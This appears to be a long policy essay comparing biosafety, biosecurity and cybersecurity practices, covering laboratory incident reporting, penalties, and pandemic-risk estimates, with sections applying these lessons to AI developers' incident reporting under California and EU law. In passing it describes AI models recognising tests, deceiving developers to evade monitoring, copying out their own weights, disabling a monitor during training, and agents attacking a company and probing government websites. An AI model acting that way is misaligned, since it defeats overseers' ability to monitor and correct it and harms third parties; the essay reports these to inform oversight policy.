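Wasi's paper describes how computer security moved away from "castle-and-moat" defences, which kept attackers outside a network and largely trusted anyone inside it. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) explains the two ideas that challenged this approach. Under *zero trust*, which emerged around 2010, a system doesn't trust a user or device just because of where it is or who owns it. *Assume breach* means designing defences as if an attacker were already inside. An employee who has logged in at the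 office might still have to prove who she is before opening a sensitive file, and the system would raise an alert if she suddenly copied thousands of them.

For biology, the paper recommends tracking biological designs securely, having friendly testers try to defeat the safeguards, and sharing information about threats. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a more detailed scheme based on the checks banks use against money laundering. Research institutions would vouch for their scientists, software would screen what the AI tools produced, and a third layer would monitor people's behaviour over time. This relies less on recognising dangerous designs, which is difficult because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do.

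Biologists have already borrowed a practice from computer security. In October 2025 researchers reported that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Hindustan Times says the screening companies distributed fixes before the paper appeared, as a software company might after a private warning about a bug. The researchers tested the designs only on computers and did not show that any would be dangerous.

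RAND recommended a similar change in August 2026. According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, RAND thinks restricting access is still necessary but won't stop determined groups with enough resources, so it wants more monitoring and earlier responses. Someone who tries several AI models, contacts several DNA suppliers and buys materials from different shops may not worry any one of them, but an organisation that saw the whole pattern could be alarmed.

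Shared controls, such as a check on unusual copying, can catch a thief, a confused employee or a misaligned AI agent. But assuming a breach works best when people can repair the damage. A company can restore a deleted database from a backup, but the deaths in an epidemic are permanent. CGSR (2026), a report on a workshop at a US national laboratory, says people will have to learn to accept some biological insecurity. That may be realistic for small risks, but it is a poor reason to relax the controls on a virus that could start a pandemic, or on model weights, since a company can't recover every copy after a theft.

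Writers on computer security have also drawn lessons from biology. Stacey and Bar-Yam (2013), in *Principles of Security*, argued that computer networks should copy the immune system, which acts at the skin and in the blood so that each cell doesn't have to defend itself alone. Corn, in *What can cybersecurity learn from biosecurity?*, draws on his time on a university biosafety committee. He admired its audited procedures for training and incident reports, and was startled by how seriously researchers took them compared with people in his own field.

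### A test for borrowed lessons

Before copying a practice from another field, AI developers can ask which feature of that field makes the practice work and whether AI shares that feature. The answers may differ for two practices used in the same laboratory.

| Laboratory practice | What it relies on | Does AI share this? |
|---|---|---|
| Require two people to open a store | People control the only way in | Yes, while the weights stay on guarded servers |
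| Test a barrier once a year | The hazard behaves the same during the test | Not if the model recognises tests |
| Expect staff to protect themselves | Carelessness hurts the careless person first | Rarely |
| Regulate a fixed list of agents | Dangerous agents are few and change slowly | No, and this is becoming less true of biology |

The test is harder to apply when a practice relies on several features. Grading safeguards by level makes sense for AI models as well as bacteria, because some hazards of each kind are worse than others. But a laboratory also needs to know how dangerous an organism is before it chooses a level, and an AI developer may not know what a new model can do. The developer could still grade its safeguards and add a safety margin for what its tests have missed.

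The division between biosafety and biosecurity depends on distinguishing hazards that have no goals from people who do. This is usually possible with a software bug and a criminal, so the division applies reasonably well to AI accidents and AI misuse. It doesn't fit misalignment as well, because the hazard is an AI system that may itself be pursuing a goal.

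## Do security rules weaken laboratory safety?

Laboratories can learn from each other's accidents only if someone reports them. In July and December 2000, two microbiologists died after being infected at work with *Neisseria meningitidis*, a bacterium that causes meningitis. Investigators then found 14 earlier unreported laboratory infections with the same bacterium, eight of them fatal. According to *Biological Laboratories* (2010), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, better reporting of those cases might have prevented the two deaths.

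Congress passed its main biosecurity laws in 2001 and 2002, so they can't explain that silence. But critics think the laws gave laboratories another reason to keep quiet. Suppose a technician pricks her finger on a contaminated needle because its holder is badly designed. She and her employer want her to get treatment, but a formal report may bring an inspection, a fine, a suspended registration or questions about her honesty. If they don't report the accident, she may recover, but other laboratories won't learn about the flaw and will keep using the same holder.

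The effect of a penalty depends on what it punishes. Suppose a report would cost the institution $50,000 in lost work, and hiding the exposure would cost it $500,000 if the regulator found out. On money alone, the institution should report whenever the chance of discovery is above

$50,000 / $500,000 = 10%.

If a report also leads to a suspension that raises the total cost to $300,000, the institution has a financial reason to report only when the chance of discovery is above 60%. Penalties for hiding an accident therefore encourage reporting, while penalties for having one discourage it. American law has both kinds, so its overall effect could be to increase or reduce reporting.

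### One form for thefts, losses and releases

An American institution that discovers a possible theft, loss or release of a select agent must tell the Federal Select Agent Program within 24 hours and send in a completed Form 3 within seven days. A loss means the institution can't account for an agent. A release means a worker was exposed or the agent got past the primary barriers, such as a ventilated cabinet.

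Under the 2002 law, the police must also be told about thefts and losses, and public health authorities about dangerous releases. *Entities’ Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), explains that an institution must call the police even if it has already recovered the material. CDC then reviews security and contacts the FBI if appropriate. After a release, CDC checks that the institution has told the public health agencies named in its incident plan.

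Some institutions object to reporting releases on the same form as thefts. One told the inspector general that many people associate this grouping with illegal activity and possible punishment. It suggested a separate form for releases, which are probably much more common. Another wanted the government to "decriminalize" the process and complained of an attitude of "guilty first".

A separate form would be an easy improvement, but it would leave the penalties unchanged. CDC can revoke an institution's registration or refer it to the inspector general for a fine, whichever form it fills in. CDC says that reports do not automatically lead to fines and that it tries to work with institutions before punishing them. In Canada, a single regulator receives several kinds of report on more than one form. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* describes an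 online portal with standard forms for exposures, non-exposures and other incidents. After an exposure, the laboratory must also send a follow-up report on the causes and what it has done about them.

### Two cases in Texas

In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, the disease caused by *Brucella* bacteria, after helping to clean a chamber used in experiments. Doctors diagnosed it in April. *Brucella* was then on the select agent list, so the university had to report the infection immediately, but it didn't tell the CDC until a year later, after a campaign group called the Sunshine Project asked for its records. Blood tests in 2006 also suggested that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever, and the university didn't report those results on time either.

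CDC halted all the university's select agent research in June 2007. Its inspectors then found other problems, including unapproved people with access to the agents. In 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million.

This case supports the security rules more than it might seem to. The university suffered mainly because it failed to report the infection and broke other rules, and a prompt report would probably have done it much less harm. Other universities could learn that hiding an infection is dangerous. But they could also notice that one late report led to a wider inspection and stopped every select agent project on the campus, including those of scientists who had nothing to do with the infection. A laboratory with minor faults might worry about what inspectors would find if it reported a needlestick.

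The other case began in January 2003, when Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported to the university that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Dozens of FBI agents came to Lubbock to look for them. Butler then signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but he later withdrew it, saying that investigators had pressed him into it. Prosecutors charged him with lying to the FBI, and added charges about his shipments of plague samples, his taxes and payments from drug companies.

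A jury acquitted Butler of lying about the vials and of most of the charges related to plague. It convicted him on 47 counts, 44 involving money from research contracts and three involving a shipment of samples to Tanzania. He received a two-year prison sentence.

The government had good reason to investigate, because the 30 missing vials of plague bacteria could have been stolen, and the anthrax letters had been sent little more than a year earlier. Butler didn't go to prison for making a report. But a scientist who had misplaced a tube could reasonably conclude that reporting it might lead the FBI to examine her accounts and old shipping records. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes fear among prominent American scientists after the first prosecutions under the new laws.

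A separate form for accidents wouldn't have helped Butler, because he reported a loss, and the police would still have had to consider theft. The risk of discouraging reports is probably hardest to avoid when material goes missing. After a needlestick, everyone usually knows what happened, so there is less reason to involve the police.

### What laboratories say about reporting

CDC asked for the inspector general's study because it was worried about laboratories that never reported anything. From 2013 to 2015, 201 of 275 registered institutions reported no theft, loss or release. These institutions may have been very careful or very small, or they may have had incidents they didn't report.

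HHS OIG chose 22 institutions that varied in size, type and record of compliance, and sent them an online survey in 2017. One had left the programme, so the analysis covered the other 21. Fourteen had reported at least one event since registering, and seven had reported none. Ten of the 21 named actual or possible obstacles to reporting. Eight of those ten mentioned fear of the consequences, such as punishment (five institutions) or a damaged reputation (four). Three said the process was burdensome.

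Three of the seven institutions that had never made a report mentioned fear of punishment, compared with two of the 14 that had. Fear may have kept some of the seven from reporting, or the others may have found that reporting wasn't as bad as they expected. The seven were also smaller, with an average of three laboratories instead of nine, so they had fewer chances to have an accident. With so few institutions, the difference in how many mentioned fear could also be due to chance.

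The inspector general found no evidence that any of the 21 were underreporting, but this is only mildly reassuring. The seven institutions that had reported nothing said they had had nothing to report, and from 2013 to 2015 inspectors had not cited any of them for failing to report. But inspectors can't easily find an accident that nobody wrote down. The office that sent the survey can also fine institutions for breaking the rules, so an institution that had hidden an exposure had an obvious reason not to say so.

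Biosafety officers gave a gloomier picture when somebody without the power to fine them asked. David Manheim, whose objections to the comparison between biology and AI appear above, sent a survey to the mailing list of a biosafety association in January 2020. Manheim, in *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices* (2021), reports answers from 60 officers, most of them apparently in the United States. Of these, 82% agreed that something discouraged laboratory workers from reporting incidents. The 49 officers in this group could choose several reasons:

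| What discourages reporting | Officers who chose it |
|---|---|
| Fear of losing funding | 29 (59%) |
| Fear of losing a job | 25 (51%) |
| Complexity, difficulty and other factors | 25 (51%) |
| Social pressure | 24 (49%) |

Fewer than one in ten eligible people seem to have answered the survey. Officers who worry about reporting may have been more likely to reply, or those with the worst laboratories may have chosen not to. The survey also asked officers what might discourage workers from reporting accidents, and did not count the accidents workers had hidden.

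A third source is CDC's own laboratories. After several accidents in 2014, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to anthrax, CDC asked outside experts to review its safety. They said in 2015 that some staff feared negative consequences if they reported accidents. CDC was encouraging everyone else to report at the time. But the experts examined the laboratories' general culture, and their findings don't show how much of the fear came from security rules and how much from ordinary worries about a manager's reaction.

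### Silence without select agent rules

People also fail to report accidents in places where the American security laws don't apply. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* reports that an anonymous Belgian survey covering 2007 to 2012 found many events that had not been publicly known. The survey covered clinical as well as research laboratories, and only a quarter of respondents worked at biosafety level 3.

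*Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* comes closer to measuring behaviour. It compared questionnaire answers from workers in Brazil with the official accident records, and found that 13 of 29 accidents were missing from the records. Some of these were scratches and falls, and none of the workers were subject to American regulators. In *Quantifying the magnitude of hazardous incidents among laboratory staff in Kenya*, 89 of 116 laboratory workers had experienced a hazardous incident, and 56 of those 89 had reported it. Only 25 of the 116 worked at a place with a system for reporting such exposures, so the lack of a reporting system may have mattered more than fear.

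Hospitals have the same problem. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* reviews 110 articles, which mention barriers to reporting 748 times in total. Fear of adverse consequences, including lawsuits, blame and other people's judgement, is the most common barrier with 161 mentions, followed by problems with the reporting process with 110. These counts reflect what researchers write about more than what stops nurses from reporting. Still, fear of reporting is evidently common even in jobs that have no list of dangerous pathogens and no FBI checks.

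Many accidents would therefore probably go unreported even in a laboratory with no security rules. None of these studies measures how many more go unreported because of the rules, which is the relevant figure.

Some evidence suggests that security rules may instead encourage reporting. The number of reports to the Federal Select Agent Program rose every year from 2004 to 2010, with a large increase after the program issued guidance in 2008 on what to report. One officer in Manheim's survey guessed that staff at his or her institution reported far fewer than 5% of near misses, but perhaps more than 95% of incidents with more dangerous pathogens, such as select agents. That guess would fit with legal duties and serious hazards making people more careful about reporting. A quarter of the officers said that legal penalties for not reporting were one reason workers reported.

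More reports could also mean more accidents, more laboratories, broader definitions or better awareness of the rules, which is CDC's explanation. Definitions can make a large difference. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the select agent rules don't require a report of a spill inside a ventilated cabinet, since the worker isn't exposed, but NIH requires a report of every spill involving a pathogen with recombinant DNA. A laboratory that had ten spills of such a pathogen inside a cabinet could therefore report ten incidents to NIH and none under the select agent rules.

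### How other industries reduced the fear

GAO looked at how aviation, nuclear power and health care encourage people to report mistakes. In 1975, investigators of a fatal airline crash in Virginia concluded that earlier crews had run into similar problems in the same area, and that sharing their experiences might have prevented the crash. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and pilots, set up a reporting system but received few reports in the first months. Within a year it had handed the system to NASA, because people were reluctant to report their own errors to the agency that could punish them.

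NASA removes identifying details from the reports and destroys the parts that identify the sender. The FAA generally can't use a report to punish the person who sent it, and it offers pilots some immunity for their errors, though not for crimes or accidents. By 2008 NASA was receiving about 50,000 reports a year. Some FAA staff suspected that pilots were reporting mainly to gain immunity, but a report sent for that reason can still reveal a confusing map or a broken light.

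Participants can quickly lose trust in such a system if the law does not protect its promise of confidentiality. Four major airlines left a different voluntary programme after courts forced it to disclose information, although they later returned.

American nuclear companies created a central organisation of their own after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Staff at the power stations raise about 400,000 concerns a year, and managers forward 3,000 to 4,000 of the more serious ones to the organisation. It does not reveal which station sent them, but workers have no confidentiality within their own station. This system has had failures too. In 2002 a power station in Ohio turned out to have a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of its reactor vessel, and investigators partly blamed a weak safety culture.

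Hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs let staff report to an internal system or to a confidential one run by NASA. The internal system grew from about 300 reports in 2000 to 75,000 in 2005, while NASA received roughly one report for every 1,000 sent internally. Sending reports to an outside body seems to have mattered a lot to pilots but very little to these hospital workers, perhaps because the hospitals worked hard to convince staff that managers wanted to fix problems, not punish people. At another hospital, an anonymous and confidential electronic system was associated with a 33.6% increase in reports, according to *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*.

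GAO concluded that lower reporting thresholds and limited immunity could make the select agent system more useful. The agriculture department agreed with all three of GAO's recommendations for the system, but the health department rejected two and accepted the third only in part. GAO also suggested a voluntary national system for all biological laboratories that would be open to every worker and strongly protect those who report.

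These industries are a good guide to what might help, but they had advantages that a pathogen laboratory lacks. A pilot who reports a near collision was almost certainly not trying to crash, but an institution that reports a missing tube may have a thief on its staff, and a promise to erase the reporter's name from the record could hinder a police investigation. Immunity is therefore much easier to justify for reporting a needlestick injury than for reporting a loss.

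### What the rules cost in research

Security rules might also affect safety by making research slower and more expensive. *Pathogen Security* describes an argument by the scientists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman that such rules may hold back work on treatments and vaccines, leaving the public more vulnerable to the diseases the rules are meant to guard against.

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for such effects in the published research on anthrax and the Ebola virus. Overall, the field grew after 2002, with more papers, more researchers and more collaboration between organisations, but the number of papers per dollar fell sharply. Elizabeth Casman, who led the work, told The Scientist (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*) that there were on average 17 anthrax papers for every $1 million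 of funding before 2002 and only three afterwards. Across the two diseases, the researchers estimated that the cost per paper rose roughly two to five times, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism*.

It is hard to know how much of this increase the rules caused. Guards, inventories and background checks cost money, and paperwork takes time away from research. But the government was also rapidly increasing funding for the field. Suppose funding grows tenfold and the number of papers only doubles, because new laboratories take years to build and new researchers take years to train. Papers per dollar will then fall by 80% even without new rules. A fairer test would compare anthrax with an unlisted disease whose funding had grown just as fast, but such a disease would be hard to find.

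Research output is also a poor measure of laboratory safety, because the number of papers can't tell us whether security rules made people safer. If security costs led a university to postpone replacing an old ventilated cabinet, its staff would be less safe. But those costs might instead lead it to close a badly run laboratory, which would make people safer even though the number of papers fell.

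### A study that could answer the question

A good study would have to compare reported accidents with all accidents, because the number of reports alone can't show whether workers are reporting a larger share. Suppose 40 workers have exposures in a year and 20 of them report. After the government promises not to punish people for accidents, the number of reports rises to 30. If there were still 40 exposures, the share reported has risen from 50% to 75%, and the promise has worked. If there were 60 exposures, the share is still 50%, and the laboratories have become more dangerous.

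The government could test a new reporting system by introducing it at a randomly chosen half of institutions a year before the rest. Under the new system, institutions would report releases on a separate form, with a written promise that honest reports of accidents won't lead to fines. All institutions would still report thefts and losses to the police. An independent body with no power to punish could then survey workers anonymously about their exposures and compare the answers with the official reports, as the Brazilian researchers did. Clinic visits and alarms from ventilated cabinets would provide a second check, because workers also forget some exposures.

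Such a study would need many institutions, since serious exposures are rare. It would also show only the effect of changing how the government treats reports, not the effect of repealing the security laws. The first effect is probably more useful to know, because hardly anyone proposes to stop securing pathogens such as anthrax.

Canada already has part of the necessary system. Its laboratories must keep an internal record of every incident, and inspectors check that those incidents also appear in reports to the government. Even so, *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* says officials have been unable to determine how much underreporting there is. The check can find an accident that a laboratory recorded and didn't report, but not one that a worker never mentioned.

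### Incident reports from AI developers

AI companies now face similar incentives. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

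The Act counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk that the law covers actually causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

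The list mixes security, accidents and misalignment, and one office receives all the reports. A developer that finds a copy of its weights on an unknown server therefore knows where to report it, even before learning whether a thief, a careless engineer or the model itself put it there. But the theft of a model's weights counts under the first heading only if somebody gets hurt, whereas a model's deception can count before it has harmed anyone. Most near misses involving theft or ordinary error would never reach the office, although GAO found that near misses were a particularly rich source of lessons in other industries.

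Under the EU's AI Act, serious incidents must be reported to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. These incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and lasting disruption of essential services such as electricity. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025 to help companies comply, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of essential infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Its examples of a breach include the theft of a model's weights and a model copying out its own weights, and these count even if no one is injured.

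| | US select agents | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | CDC or the agriculture department | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office |
| Who can impose or seek a fine | The inspector general, for CDC's cases | The Attorney General | The Commission, which includes the AI Office |
| Maximum fine for an institution or company | $500,000 in the 2002 law | $1 million per violation, for large developers | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

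California's arrangement is a little closer to the aviation model, because the office that collects the reports can't sue the company. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the office must publish an anonymized yearly summary. But the office may pass reports to other parts of the government, and the law doesn't bar their use against the sender. In the EU, officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but a company reports to the same body that can fine it, much as pilots did before the FAA handed its reporting system to NASA.

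Both laws also penalise companies that fail to report, which should encourage reporting if the authorities have a reasonable chance of finding out about the failure. California adds protection for employees who warn the authorities about serious dangers. This may encourage reporting more than a larger fine would, because many incidents inside an AI company are invisible to outsiders.

Companies may still worry about the consequences of disclosure. In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies at about the same time. According to another Axios report, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part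 in the attack, so it can't have been a reaction to the disclosure.

It is too early to say whether the inquiries have made companies more secretive. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press, so Hawley's inquiry does not seem to have silenced it. But this is weak evidence about what other companies will do, because OpenAI had a good chance of being caught if it kept quiet. An attack on another company or a government website leaves traces that the victim may find.

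A company probably has more incentive to hide an incident when a model misbehaves entirely inside the company. If a model disables a monitor during training and an engineer restores it an hour later, perhaps only five people will ever know. If legislators investigated only the companies that admitted such events, the next company would be less likely to admit one. Legislators can't ignore serious harm just because a company was honest about it. But they could ask all the large developers for the same internal records, as Canadian inspectors do with laboratories, so that a company would gain less by staying silent.

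## Can accidents and attacks be measured on one scale?

Accident reports can help officials estimate risks as well as fix faults. If officials know how often laboratory workers catch infections, they can estimate how often a dangerous virus might escape, and weigh the possible deaths against the benefits of the research. Attacks with laboratory pathogens are too rare to provide a similar record. A government dividing its money between preventing accidents and preventing attacks would want both risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths per year. So far, researchers have mostly estimated only the risk from accidents.

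### How an escape estimate works

The usual method multiplies how often a worker catches an infection, how likely that infection is to spread widely, and how many people would die if it did. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) applies this method to experiments that might produce a bird flu virus able to spread between people.

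They took the infection rate from reports to the Federal Select Agent Program, which recorded four infections in level 3 laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years. (One laboratory working for one year is a laboratory-year.) That is about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Models put the chance that an infected worker would start a wide outbreak at between 5% and 60%, so the chance that a laboratory starts a pandemic in a given year is between

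0.2% × 5% = 0.01%

and

0.2% × 60% = 0.12%,

which they round to 0.1%.

To estimate the harm, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people, the same share as in earlier flu pandemics, and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. The 60% figure is close to the death rate among people known to have caught H5N1. They concluded that each laboratory-year of this work would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths.

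The paper's smallest pandemic toll, 2 million deaths, doesn't follow from its inputs. 24% of 7 billion people is 1.68 billion, and 1% of those is about 17 million. The expected toll is still roughly right, because 0.01% of 17 million is 1,700, close to the paper's 2,000. A toll of 2 million would have given 200. The inputs also imply a largest toll of 1.6 billion deaths instead of 1.4 billion, a small difference in a range this wide.

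An expected toll of 2,000 deaths is a yearly average. In nearly every year nobody would die, and in a very few years millions would. If ten laboratories did this work for ten years, the chance of at least one pandemic would be about 1% on the low estimate and 10% on the high one.

The result also depends on which records are used. Lipsitch and Inglesby also looked at the level 3 laboratories of the US institute for infectious disease research, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003. That is about a 1% chance of infection per full-time worker per year. At that rate, a laboratory with ten such workers would have an infection about once a decade, roughly 50 times the rate from the select agent reports.

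Lipsitch and Inglesby called their calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might be too high or too low. Most laboratories doing this work have better containment than an ordinary level 3 laboratory, and a virus that spreads between animals may not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years include level 2 and level 4 laboratories, while all four infections occurred at level 3, so the true level 3 rate is probably higher. Other countries may also have lower safety standards than the United States.

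### Why Fouchier's estimate was 40 million times lower

Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team in the H5N1 dispute, replied in January 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He estimated that a worker in his laboratory would catch an infection and pass it on less than once every 33 billion years. He called this risk negligible, given that the planet is only about 5 billion years old.

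He started from the same select agent reports and the same 5% to 60% chance of spread, so the whole gap comes from his adjustments. The table compares the upper ends of the two estimates.

| Fouchier's assumption | Lowers the estimate by a factor of |
|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so the count is below one instead of four | 4 |
| His laboratory has 10 workers, and the average one had about 34 | 3.4 |
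| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs prevent most infections | 10 |
| Vaccination prevents 65% of the rest | 2.9 |
| Prompt antiviral drugs prevent 80% of what remains | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off much less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine keeps an exposed worker away from other people | 100 |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 |

The first five factors make an infection about 2,000 times less likely, and the last three make its spread about 20,000 times less likely. Together they lower the estimate by a factor of about 40 million.

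Three round numbers (10, 100 and 100) account for a factor of 100,000. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured how well the individual precautions in his laboratory worked, and that the 10 was an assumption. He reasoned that a quarantined worker would meet at most one person over five days instead of about 100.

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called the factor of 10 arbitrary. They thought that drugs and vaccination would make a worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. They also said that Fouchier had counted some protection twice, because many of the workers in the original records had already received vaccines or prompt treatment.

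They also had a good answer to his point about viruses. When an event has not occurred in a given number of trials, a common rule of thumb puts its highest plausible rate at 3 divided by that number. There were no virus infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, so the highest plausible rate is 3/2,044, or about 0.15% per laboratory-year. That record is therefore compatible with a rate only slightly below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used.

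Fouchier also assumed, by multiplying, that the precautions fail independently. But the antiviral drugs and the quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If staff miss one exposure in ten, the workers exposed in those cases get neither, so the two measures together can't reduce the risk by more than a factor of 10, however well they work on everyone else. Fouchier's figures for them multiply to a factor of 500. He thought that electronic monitoring and inspection made an unnoticed exposure unlikely, but Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that most laboratory-acquired infections have no known cause.

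Some accidents also begin in one laboratory and infect people in another. In three incidents at the CDC in 2014, staff sent out material they wrongly believed was harmless or free of a dangerous virus. Airtight cabinets and vaccinated workers in the first laboratory do not protect people in the second, who have no reason to take special care.

Fouchier was right that an average for all laboratories is a poor guide to the risk at an unusually careful one, and his critics agreed that an assessment should take its extra precautions into account. But 33 billion years isn't a believable figure for any laboratory run by people. It assumes that every precaution works as planned, when a single mislabelled tube could affect the risk more than everything included in the calculation.

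The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the virus would be. Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this would weaken the case for doing the experiments, whose stated purpose was to learn which flu viruses might start a human pandemic. If ferrets are a poor model for people, the experiments are somewhat less dangerous, but they could also lead health officials to focus on the wrong viruses.

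Neither side was neutral. Fouchier ran the kind of research at issue, and Lipsitch had already argued against it in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014). Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people with no personal stake to carry out the official assessment.

Neither calculation included theft. Lipsitch and Inglesby said somebody ought to estimate the risk that an insider would steal a virus or that an outsider would recreate one from a published paper. They called the probability very low but "not zero", and didn't estimate it themselves.

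### How the official assessment treated attacks

The US government paid an outside firm to assess the risks of both accidents and attacks. Gryphon Scientific won the $1.1 million contract from NIH in March 2015, during the pause in funding for some gain-of-function research, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Casagrande (2016) presented the results to the government's biosecurity advisory board in January 2016, in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*.

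Gryphon calculated the accident risk in stages. It first compared how often workers would catch an infection, using fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident. It then simulated whether an infection would start a local outbreak, whether the outbreak would escape control, and how many people would fall ill. In the simulations, only a small minority of accidents with the most contagious flu viruses led to a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks became pandemics.

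The firm didn't have enough data to estimate the absolute rate of accidents, so it compared the risks of different kinds of work. For example, it estimated that work with pandemic flu at biosafety level 3 was about a tenth as likely to infect a worker as work with seasonal flu at biosafety level 2. Such comparisons can help a laboratory choose between two projects, but a government would need absolute rates to estimate how many pandemics to expect in a century.

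Gryphon called its treatment of attacks on laboratories "semi-quantitative". Its staff collected past cases of malicious acts, compared them with the security at high-containment laboratories, and listed the threats that seemed plausible, such as a bombing by an outsider or a theft by an insider. They then matched each threat to an accident with similar results. They could estimate the harm with the same models they used for accidents, because a contagious virus spreads in the same way however the first person caught it.

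The first infection does differ in that a laboratory monitors its workers' health and can isolate them, while nobody is monitoring a member of the public whom an attacker has secretly infected. Gryphon therefore judged that such a secret infection was much more likely to start an outbreak than a laboratory accident.

Gryphon couldn't say how often such attacks would happen, so it calculated how often they would have to happen to be as dangerous as accidents. As an invented example, suppose a group of laboratories has one accidental infection every ten years, and one in ten of these starts an outbreak. Accidents then cause one outbreak per century. If every secret attack on the public also started an outbreak, one attack per century would be as dangerous as the accidents. Gryphon found that the actual figure was one attack every 50 to 200 years. Given how often similar acts had occurred in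 the past, Casagrande concluded that biosecurity deserved as much consideration as biosafety.

This is a clever way to compare the two risks without inventing a probability of attack. Readers can apply their own estimate, concluding that security matters at least as much as safety if they think such a theft is likely within 50 years, or that it matters less if they expect one every 5,000 years. But the threshold depends on the accident estimate. If accidents are ten times rarer than Gryphon assumed, an attack every 500 to 2,000 years would match them. An error of that size would not be surprising, given the dispute between Fouchier and his critics.

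Gryphon used another method to assess the risk from publishing results. It asked whether an experiment's results would help an attacker and whether similar methods were already public. If similar methods were public, it counted no remaining risk from publishing. This part of the assessment produced no rate, so its findings could not be added to the accident figures.

The advisory board asked for comments on whether the assessment overstated or understated particular risks, according to NSABB's *All Session I Presentations* (2016). In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, Klotz (2015) complained of having less than a month for about a thousand pages. He reviewed only the chapter on accidents, not those on deliberate acts, which made sense because he had written about laboratory escapes before. Even after the assessment, Inglesby and Relman (2016) said in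 *How likely is it that biological agents will be used deliberately* that the debate had paid little attention to deliberate misuse.

### Why an attacker has no fixed probability

The Department of Homeland Security had earlier tried to estimate the likelihood of an attack, which Gryphon avoided doing. Its 2006 assessment of bioterrorism divided an attack into steps, such as choosing an agent and choosing a target, and experts estimated the probability of each choice. Multiplying the probabilities for a given sequence of choices gave the likelihood of that attack, much as a fault tree does for an accident.

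The National Research Council objected in 2008 that terrorists, like thieves, choose what to do in the light of the defences they face.

Suppose experts believe that a group would attack target A with 90% probability and target B with 10%. A successful attack would kill 1,000 people at A or 800 at B, so the expected toll of an attack is

0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 800 = 980.

The government then makes A completely safe. If the probabilities stay fixed, the expected toll falls to 0.1 × 800 = 80, and the defences seem to have removed 92% of the risk. But if the group notices and attacks B instead, the toll is 800, and the defences have removed only 18%. The government may have spent its whole budget on A because of the first calculation.

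The council wanted the department to model terrorists as people who pursue goals and respond to what they see. Such a model can still be quantitative. An analyst can work out which attack would look best to a group after each defence, then choose the defence that leaves the group with the worst options. But the analyst still has to guess what the group wants, what it knows and whether it will attack at all. Some attackers have little choice of target. A disgruntled technician may have access to only one freezer, so a fixed probability may describe her choice of target reasonably well, but not her decision to steal.

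### What a count of past events leaves out

Counting past events would avoid this modelling. David Manheim and Gregory Lewis compiled 71 for *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, covering laboratory accidents, weapons programmes and terrorism with especially dangerous pathogens. Only six are deliberate uses or tests, and the evidence for most of these is disputed or incomplete. On a quick reading, accidents look more than ten times as common as attacks.

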